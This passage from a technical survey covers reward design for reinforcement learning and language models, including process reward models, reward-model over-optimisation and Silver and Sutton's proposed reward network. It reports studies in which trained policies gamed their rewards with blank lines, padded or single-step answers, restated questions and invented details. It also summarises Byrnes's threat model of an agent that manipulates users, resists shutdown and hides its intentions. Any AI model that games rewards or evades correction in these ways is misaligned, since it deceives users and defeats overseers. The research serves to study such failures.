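The expected sum of all later rewards is then zero, so the agent can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards. With worse predictions, it must also estimate the rewards still to come. Keeping the same best policy doesn't ensure that the agent finds it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove because learning may settle on a policy that isn't optimal.

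Another difficulty is that the last state often reveals the result. If the robot's final state includes a count of delivered parcels, the network can ignore all earlier states and give the last step all the credit. The method therefore feeds the network the changes between consecutive steps, so that it has to remember that the robot loaded the parcel. The network has a memory, and its predictions tend to stay constant until something relevant happens, which reduces spurious rewards but doesn't eliminate them.

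In one artificial task, only the first two of 20 moves affected the outcome. Learners with potential-based shaping took far longer to learn it than RUDDER did, and the gap grew exponentially with the delay. Shaping leaves the original reward at the end, so the learner still has to trace it back through every step in between. Across 52 Atari games, the same algorithm learned faster with RUDDER than without it on 32 games and more slowly on 20. Its final scores with RUDDER, averaged over three runs per game, were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. The advantage was clearest in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*, where RUDDER moved reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steer the ball.

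*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. One gives every step an equal share of the return, which the paper presents as an intuitive solution to the optimal reward problem. Another fits a reward for each step so that the sum comes as close as possible to the return:

$$\min_{\hat r}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

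Here *R* is the return of the whole episode. The fitted rewards may not add up to exactly *R*, so the RUDDER guarantee doesn't apply without a final correction.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. A checker compares the final answer with the known one and gives a core reward of 1 or 0. A *process reward model* scores each step. The first such models learned from people who read solutions and marked each step as right or wrong, which is slow and expensive.

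Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human markers with sampling. From each step, a language model called the completer writes *N* different endings. If *k* of them reach the correct answer, the step can get either of two labels:

$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & k\ge 1\\ 0 & k=0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{k}{N}$$

If three of eight endings are correct, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. A process reward model then learns to predict the labels, so it can score a new solution without sampling endings or having the correct answer.

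Human markers judge whether a step is correct, while these sampled labels measure whether the completer can still reach the right answer from that step. A wrong step therefore gets a good label if the completer usually corrects the mistake, and a sound step gets a bad one if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat this as a basic division among process reward models, some of which estimate a step's value for the final answer while others estimate its correctness.

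Wang, Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of label against 160 steps they had marked by hand. With four endings per step and a strong completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86 per cent of the time. More endings made the hard labels worse, because a mistaken step is labelled good if even one ending happens to reach the right answer. If a completer recovers from a mistake 5 per cent of the time, the mistake has about a 19 per cent chance of a good label with four endings (1 − 0.95⁴) and about a 56 per cent chance with sixteen. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of endings grew.

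Wang, Li and colleagues then used the trained model as a reward for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They compared this reward model with one that scored only whole solutions.

| Training | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Reward for the whole solution | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reward for each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

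The step rewards added about two percentage points to what the outcome reward had already achieved. In a separate test, the reward models were used to pick the best of many candidate solutions to MATH problems. The model trained on Wang, Li and colleagues' sampled labels did better than one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. But it had four times as much training data, and its training solutions resembled the candidates more closely, so the test doesn't show that sampled labels are better than human ones.

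### Rewarding progress

A label such as *k*/*N* is a value estimate, and using it as a reward repeats the error of giving the robot a fixed bonus for reaching C. A step scores well if it comes at a promising point in the solution, even if the step itself contributes nothing. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change in the chance of success instead:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

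Here *Q*^μ is the probability that a policy μ, called the *prover*, finishes correctly after the given step. A step that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.3, and one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.85 earns −0.05. With value labels, the second step would score higher, at 0.85 against 0.5.

Using the trained policy itself as the prover would add nothing, because standard algorithms already compute that policy's advantages from the outcome reward. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so their results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

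One way to adjust the prover's strength is to let it make *K* attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Suppose one candidate step leaves *p* at 0.1 and another leaves it at 0.3. Their success probabilities differ by 0.2 with one attempt, about 0.42 with four, and only about 0.03 with thirty-two. In experiments where the rewards guided a search for solutions, Setlur and colleagues got the best results with four attempts. They also concluded from their analysis that the prover must broadly agree with the policy about which steps are good.

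They train a verifier to predict the prover's progress and combine it with the policy's own expected outcome, *Q*^π. The score that drives the update for each step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$$

The only progress counted in a step's score is its own. If the progress of all later steps were added, the intermediate terms would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That sum would carry no information beyond the outcome. Counting one step at a time therefore provides the extra guidance, but it also gives up the shaping guarantee. Suppose the policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time after step X and 40 per cent after step Y, and the prover's progress is 0 for X and 0.3 for Y. With α = 1, the scores are 0.5 and 0.7, so the update favours Y even though it is worse for the policy.

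On language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points over training on outcomes alone, and matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the data. The trained models also solved some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. The best prover for both sizes was the original 2-billion-parameter model, although the policies overtook it within a few updates. Setlur and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to exploration, because progress rewards reinforce useful steps even in failed solutions, where an outcome reward penalises every step.

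### Rewards from the ratio of two models

Sampling several endings for every step takes a lot of computation. *Implicit process rewards* avoid it. A designer starts with two copies of a language model and keeps one fixed as the reference, π_ref. The other, π_φ, learns from complete solutions labelled only as correct or incorrect. Each token, a word or piece of a word, then earns

$$r_t=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

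where β sets the scale. During training, the sum of these terms over a whole solution serves as its score, and the model adjusts π_φ until high scores go with correct answers:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

The function σ turns the score into a probability. If β is 0.1 and a token's probability rises from 0.3 under the reference model to 0.6 under the trained model, its reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. If the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.14. Each token's reward is the change in a running score for the solution, much as in RUDDER. PRIME, a method that Ganqu Cui and colleagues published in 2025, uses these rewards to train a policy.

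Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, examine what happens when the language model is an agent that browses websites or calls software tools. Sampled continuations are often impossible there, because the agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file. The implicit reward also loses its meaning. When a model only writes text, its next state is certain, but a website's reply is not. The true reward then equals the log-ratio plus a further term:

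$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\,[V^*(s_{t+1})]$$

Here π\* is the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the reference, and *V*\* is its value function. The value terms cancel along the episode if transitions are deterministic, but random transitions leave a remainder that the two models alone are not enough to compute.

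Oh and colleagues prove that the log-ratio in this setting still exactly equals the advantage of the action under π\*. A company that has trained an agent by reinforcement learning can therefore score every action by comparing the agent with its earlier version, without training a reward model. Oh and colleagues used this score on five benchmarks to choose among eight attempts, predict failures and find the step where an attempt went wrong. They report better results than with dedicated reward models.

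The proof assumes that training reached the optimal policy, which real training only approximates. The score also reflects the reward the agent was trained on, so if that reward was flawed, an action that exploits the flaw will look like progress.

### Padding, and what replaces the sum

A policy can game step rewards without solving the problem. Suppose a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and training adds up the scores. A sound solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, while a padded one has eight mediocre steps that score 0.6 each. To include progress, suppose also that the prover's chance of success starts at 0.3 and that both solutions end in the right answer.

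| Rule for combining step rewards | Four sound steps | Eight padded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the progress made | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Adding up the chance of success after each step favors solutions padded with unnecessary steps. Setlur and colleagues saw an extreme case when they used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward. The trained policies only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so each restatement scored close to 1. If the reward had been the change in the prover's chance of success, each restatement would have earned about 0.

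If each step is rewarded for progress, meaning the change in the estimated chance of success, the total reward doesn't depend on the number of steps, provided the estimates are consistent. When a verifier estimates the chance of success after each step and subtracts the previous estimate, its errors cancel except those in the first and last estimates. But if it predicts progress directly and overestimates each empty remark by 0.02, twenty empty remarks add 0.4 to the total reward.

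Jie Cheng and colleagues rated each solution by its lowest step score in PURE, their 2025 training framework. They reported that training on summed rewards collapsed almost at once, while a smooth approximation to the minimum kept training stable for longer. The minimum is also closer to how a person would judge a proof, because a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. But it doesn't reward finishing, so a single true opening sentence that scores 0.98 beats a complete solution whose weakest step scores 0.9. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a policy trained on process rewards alone will eventually exploit them, and they recommended adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

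DeepSeek's researchers had similar worries and left process reward models out when they trained their R1 reasoning model in 2025. Steps in general reasoning, they found, are hard to define and hard to check. They also expected the policy to hack a learned step reward, and retraining the reward model would have complicated the process. Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better than outcome models at choosing among finished solutions, but the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. A flaw in the reward model affects the choice among a few candidates only if one of them happens to exploit it, whereas training keeps moving the policy towards any flaw that raises the reward.

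### Human step labels against none

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues at EPFL tested how the source of the labels affects reward hacking. They trained two process reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter language model, using the same solutions. The supervised model learned from the human labels in PRM800K, while the unsupervised model had no step labels or correct answers and learned from the language model's own confidence.

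To get that confidence, the team inserted a plus sign after each step up to a suspected mistake and a minus sign after the mistake. They then read off how likely the language model found those signs. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after a given step, the score for a first mistake at step *j* is

$$S(j)=\log p^-_j+\sum_{t<j}\log p^+_t$$

Suppose the probabilities of a plus after each of three steps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The probability that the first mistake is at step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.1 for step 1, 0.18 for step 3 and 0.18 for no mistake. Scoring about thirteen solutions together gave better judgements than scoring each alone. But the joint score could become very high when all the solutions had the same label, and the team had to correct for this.

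Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 language models with each reward model, using PURE's minimum rule and three runs per setting. With the supervised rewards, all three language models ended up hacking the reward.

| Policy model | Supervised step rewards | Unsupervised step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred | No hacking in 532 iterations |
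| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked at about 30 | Hacked at about 100 |

The two kinds of reward also led to different failures. Policies trained on the supervised rewards began to answer with blank lines, which received a reward of about 0.65. Under the minimum rule, that is higher than the reward for any real solution with at least one step below 0.65. With the unsupervised rewards, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. For example, when asked for the constant in the equation of a parabola, it wrote only that it would start from the two given points, and received a reward of 0.98.

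Adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems, as Cheng and colleagues had recommended, did not reliably help. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hacked the supervised rewards earlier with the check than without it. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that giving the check more weight or checking more problems might change this.

When training did not collapse, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks with the unsupervised rewards, against 43.2 per cent when trained only on whether its final answers were correct. The supervised version reached 45.8 per cent at the last checkpoint before reward hacking began.

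The type of hacking seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. One of the two reward models was trained to imitate labels and the other by reinforcement learning. Gadetsky and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the hacking by training a third model to imitate labels that the unsupervised model had produced. Policies trained on its rewards no longer gave blank answers. They hacked it by writing the entire solution as one long step, which leaves the minimum rule with only one score.

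It is still unclear why human labels led to the cruder failure. Accuracy alone can't explain it, since the unsupervised model may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating mistakes. All the policies came from one family of language models, so the ranking might not hold for other families.

### Updating the rewards during training

In those experiments the reward models stayed fixed while the policies changed. A fixed reward model learned from an earlier policy's solutions, and it becomes less reliable as the new policy's solutions move away from them. Wang, Li and colleagues observed this in Math-Shepherd. Before reinforcement learning, their reward model chose the right answer from 256 candidates on 37.3 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 35.1 per cent for a majority vote. After the policy had trained on its rewards, the reward model reached 41.1 per cent and the vote 42.3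 per cent. Setlur and colleagues also kept their verifier fixed but saw gains throughout training, so an outdated reward model doesn't always cause a collapse.

The remedy is to keep training the reward model on new outcomes. PRIME does this for language models by labelling the policy's latest solutions as correct or incorrect and updating π_φ on them. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, do it for robots. They keep a record of successful and failed episodes and compare how often each action occurs in the two groups. If *w*⁺ is the share of successful episodes in which the robot took action *a* in state *s* at a given step, and *w*⁻ is the same share for failed ones, the reward is

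$$r(s,a)=r^{\text{core}}(s)+\lambda\;\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so in practice a network learns to tell the two groups apart, and its output replaces the ratio. After each episode, the method adds the result to the record and updates the network.

Tsao and colleagues prove that if actions always have the same effects, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the core reward, whatever episodes are in the record. This is because a robot that has succeeded from some point can succeed again by repeating the same actions. An action that never appears in a successful episode earns the lowest possible bonus, so leaving a successful path early never increases the total reward.

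Chance results can make this argument fail, though updating the bonuses can correct the error. Suppose a robot can use a careful grip that works 90 per cent of the time or a quick one that works half the time. It has succeeded in nine of ten tries with the careful grip and in its only try with the quick grip. The careful grip accounts for 90 per cent of the successes and all of the failures, so its bonus is log 0.9, or about −0.11. The quick grip has no failures, so with β = 1 it gets the maximum bonus of 1. If λ is large enough, the robot will switch to the quick grip, even though it works less often.

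Now suppose it uses the quick grip ten more times and succeeds five times. The quick grip accounts for 6 of 15 successes and 5 of 6 failures, so its bonus drops to log 0.48, or about −0.73. The careful grip's bonus rises to the maximum. If the reward had been frozen before these attempts, the quick grip would still have the higher bonus.

The method did well on real robots, where actions don't always have the same effects. Tsao and colleagues report that it roughly doubled the training speed of a large model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. On several physical tasks, robots learned with the method but not from the core reward alone.

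Updating can only correct errors that show up in the outcomes. A padded solution that ends in the right answer counts as a success, and so does one with two mistakes that cancel out, though a human marker could object to both. The updates also depend on the check that defines success. The *NetHack* agent that hallucinated until a monster looked like the Oracle passed its task's check, so a reward updated from those outcomes would have come to favour eating the mould.

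## Reward models trained on human judgement, and how derived rewards differ

A program can check whether a robot delivered a parcel or whether a sum is right, but nobody can write one that checks whether a letter is tactful. For tasks like this, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a network to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. The network is called a *reward model*, and the procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

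In an early experiment in 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, using expert demonstrations and people's choices between clips of play. The agents never received the game's score as a reward, but in seven games they beat agents that only imitated the demonstrations, and they reached superhuman scores in two.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the standard procedure. A language model that has already learned from example answers writes two answers, *y*₀ and *y*₁, to a prompt *x*, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is usually another language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single score, *R*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted preference:

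$$P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if the person chose the second, so choices to which the model gave a low probability change it most. The model can learn any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, whether or not people cared about it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high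 scores to answers containing apologies.

The developers then train the policy π to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

$$r(x,y)=R(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely as at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. The average log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model learned from.

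### How over-optimisation was first measured

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term *over-optimisation* for training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the actual quality of the answers eventually falls. Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for the policy's answers.

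They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score closely followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the weight on the penalty above. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score under best-of-*n* sampling would peak at *d* = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, and then fall. Since the KL divergence for this method is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, the peak would come at about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the second curve probably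 fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping early would have, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

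Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will have an expected gold score 2 points above average. Half the apparent gain is false, but the gold score still rises. For it to fall, the proxy must make systematic errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

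The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also differ from what people really want, as when raters choose an answer that merely appears to do what they asked.

### What later studies add

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain is roughly

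$$\Delta\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and reveal nothing about any others. Choosing with this data is therefore at best like picking the highest of 2*pM* random draws, and the highest of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The rule also suggests how far to let the policy move. *K* should grow in step with log(*pM*), because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

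Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range √(log *M*) rises from about 2.5 to 3.6, so five hundred times as much data raises this term by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so these results barely distinguish the two formulas. A formula proportional to *M* explained only 57 per cent. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

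Developers usually compare reward models by *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, found that accuracy was a good guide to performance in best-of-*n* sampling. For RLHF, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, and the paper advises developers to use the best model's training recipe in their own set-up instead of the finished model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better language models.

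Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers should reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score is β*d* log *k* higher than with a single round. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and *d* = 10, the score rises by 5.4 in one round and by 8.2 in four. The calculation assumes that every round follows the same curve and that the distances add up.

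Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with small language models and a gold model in place of human judges. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the improvements levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the original model every round. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

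How policies exploit a reward model also depends on which reward model they are trained against. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), policies learned to invent specific details under one reward model and to deflect questions under another. In each case the reward model gave high scores for something it couldn't verify. Two general remedies, penalizing length and averaging over reward models from different families, made the answers worse, as rated by a separate judge.

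### Stating a goal or helping a learner reach one

A reward model is meant to specify the goal, while a derived reward is meant to help a learner reach a goal that the core reward already specifies. Most other differences between them follow from this one.

| | Reward model | Derived reward |
|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Human or AI judgements of behaviour | Core reward that learners collect |
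| What counts as an error | Scoring worse behaviour above better behaviour | Leaving the learner with less core reward than another reward would have |
| What corrects it | New judgements | Later core rewards |
| When it changes | When developers collect new labels and retrain it | During training, for as long as the process that derives it keeps running |
| Typical failure | The policy finds answers that score well but that people would reject | The reward encourages exploitation of a flawed core reward, or no longer suits a new learner or task |

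The thirst penalty that Singh, Lewis and Barto found shows why the two kinds of error differ. The penalty did not match the goal of eating, but it helped the agent eat more. If raters cared only about how much the agent ate, a reward model with the same penalty would be wrong.

Process reward models that learn from human step labels are harder to classify. They use human judgement as evidence, but developers often use them to train policies towards a goal that an answer key already defines. If the labels are fixed, a wrong final answer can't change how the model assigns rewards. When policies learned to earn a reward of 0.65 by writing blank lines, nothing in the training lowered that score. If we classify rewards by what corrects them, this one belongs with reward models rather than derived rewards, and it failed in the way reward models typically do.

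*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the policy's own log-ratio. PRIME's implicit process rewards use the same expression, but they come from the core reward because their labels record whether an answer is correct. DPO's labels are human preferences, so its implicit reward is a reward model and can be over-optimised like one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted them well. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline from over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

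Reward code written by a language model can resemble a derived reward, a reward model or neither, depending on the evidence used to revise it. If the model writes the code once from a description of the task, the result is closest to a hand-written shaping term. If it revises the code after seeing how often agents succeed, the code is partly derived, because the core reward is part of the evidence. If it revises the code because people dislike the resulting behaviour, the code works more like a reward model. The same file can therefore change category during a project.

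### Does the core reward keep a derived reward safe?

There is a simple argument that derived rewards are safer than reward models. If a policy exploits a flaw in a derived reward, it will earn less core reward, and the system will then change the derived reward. Ordinary policy training contains nothing that contradicts a fixed reward model. The argument needs three premises:

1. The core reward is sound, meaning that a higher core reward reflects better progress towards the intended goal.
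2. The correction is fast enough to prevent lasting harm.
3. Training covers the situations that matter.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the first premise does not hold. A model that answered questions about charts was rewarded only for putting its answers in the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. A reward derived from this core reward would have encouraged still better formatting and would have succeeded by its own standard.

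The first premise is easiest to satisfy where a program can check the result, as in games and mathematics. Developers also have the least need for a reward model to specify the goal in these tasks. If derived rewards turn out to cause fewer failures in practice, this may be partly because people use them on easier problems.

Most of the evidence on the second premise comes from reward models, but it is relevant to any reward that needs correcting. Wolf and colleagues' failed recoveries show that a better reward can come too late to fix a policy that has already gone wrong. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared frequent mild audits with rare severe ones, keeping the average fine equal. For instance, checking half of all answers with a fine of 1 gives an offending policy the same average fine as checking one in twenty with a fine of 10. The frequent mild audits improved the answers, but the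 rare severe ones barely did.

Derived rewards have an advantage when outcomes are easy to check, because every episode can then be used to test the reward. This doesn't help when the core reward arrives months later, or when a single mistake is irreversible. The short-horizon bias of two-level gradient methods is another obstacle. Developers can also correct reward models faster. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes adapting the reward model during training as the policy's internal states change.

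As for the third premise, Liu and colleagues report that many reward models still do poorly on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats. Derived rewards can also overfit to their training tasks, as the one learned in the four rooms did. The core reward can correct this only after the agent meets the new situation. If a delivery robot has never met a staircase, for example, its reward for delivering parcels can reflect the danger only after the robot falls. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that a system can repeat many times, where there is a reliable check and failures do little harm. Outside those conditions, it gives little reason to prefer a derived reward.

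### Silver and Sutton's reward network

In their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a reward that combines the two approaches. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Steven Byrnes quotes their explanation of where the rewards would come from in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

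Silver and Sutton begin with *grounded signals*, quantities that an agent can measure in the world, such as costs, error rates, exam results, profits or heart rates. An agent that maximised only one of these might become very capable, but users couldn't steer it towards whatever they wanted. They therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. This reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or it might be the user's exam results if they want to learn Spanish.

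The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to adjust the network. Suppose the fitness reward is the number of steps, in thousands, plus the hours of sleep. A plan with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 25, and one with 10,000 steps and 8 hours earns 18, so the agent pushes the user towards the first. The user complains of exhaustion, and the system raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 4. The plans now earn 40 and 42, so the agent switches to the second.

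Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals as the lower-level target. The advantage is that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". In a footnote they add that one can also treat the feedback as the agent's single overall reward, which the agent maximises by constructing an intrinsic reward from grounded signals. On that reading, the user's feedback is the core reward and the network's output is a derived reward.

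They present this as a sketch of one approach that may work. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applies it to the worry about a machine that covers the world in paperclips after being asked to make as many as possible. He argues that a system that aimed to support human well-being would notice people's distress as soon as it made too many, and would choose a different combination of signals. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the chapter also suggests that agents in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences, and that slow processes such as medical studies would limit reckless progress.

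### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes works on alignment for the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton describe. He agrees with much of their forecast but objects that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit every reward they mention. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise endlessly, and it could raise an exam result by bribing the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into giving better feedback.

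He devotes a section to the reply he expects from Silver and Sutton, that bi-level optimisation is more sophisticated than this. He finds their description vague, so he offers his own reading, with a caveat. In this reading, the main agent's reward function contains a second, smaller learning system, which sets the weights on perhaps a hundred real-world measurements. The user trains this smaller system with something like two buttons marked "good" and "bad". He calls the set of possible weight settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing among them is no help if every one would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

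He answers the footnote separately, arguing that if human feedback is the single overall reward, the agent can earn more by controlling the person who gives it. This undermines the first premise above, because the core reward then records what the user reports, which can differ from how the user is doing.

Byrnes also rejects the idea that feedback will arrive in time for developers to correct the reward. He accepts that developers can now watch an agent misbehave, switch it off, change the reward and try again. But he argues that an agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions until the developers could no longer intervene. Restricting the agent to short-term goals might reduce the danger, he says, but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

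The snake-pit argument depends on the claim that every setting is dangerous. Byrnes supports this claim with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he can't exploit, but he doesn't prove it, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one. Silver and Sutton's network could also do more than weight a list of measurements, since it takes in the agent's interactions with the user and might learn to detect coercion. Byrnes answers that putting another learning algorithm inside the reward changes the form of the exploitation without removing it. His examples are most convincing for agents that can deceive or overpower their users. For weaker agents, adjustments like the one to the fitness plan could work well, and Byrnes expects systems of this kind to keep improving and making money for some time.

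Sutton replied to the post on X, and Byrnes responded there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat people see in future AIs, which don't exist yet, is a property of the machines or something people project onto them. Byrnes points out that the chapter's own conclusions about future agents rest on the algorithms they would use, and he thinks the same method should apply to their motives.

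## Language models that reward themselves

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user's reports can still correct the reward. Some methods for training language models remove even that correction. The model answers questions, a formula turns its outputs into a reward, and the model trains on that reward without known answers, human ratings or any other core reward. These rewards are intrinsic, like curiosity bonuses, but most favour certainty over surprise. They appeal to developers because answer keys and raters are expensive, and because the hardest questions may have no known answers.

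### Certainty, entropy, votes and grades

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for *self-certainty*. At each position *i* in an answer *o*, the model gives every token *j* in its vocabulary *V* a probability *p*ᵢ(*j*). Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution *U*, which treats all tokens as equally likely, and these probabilities:

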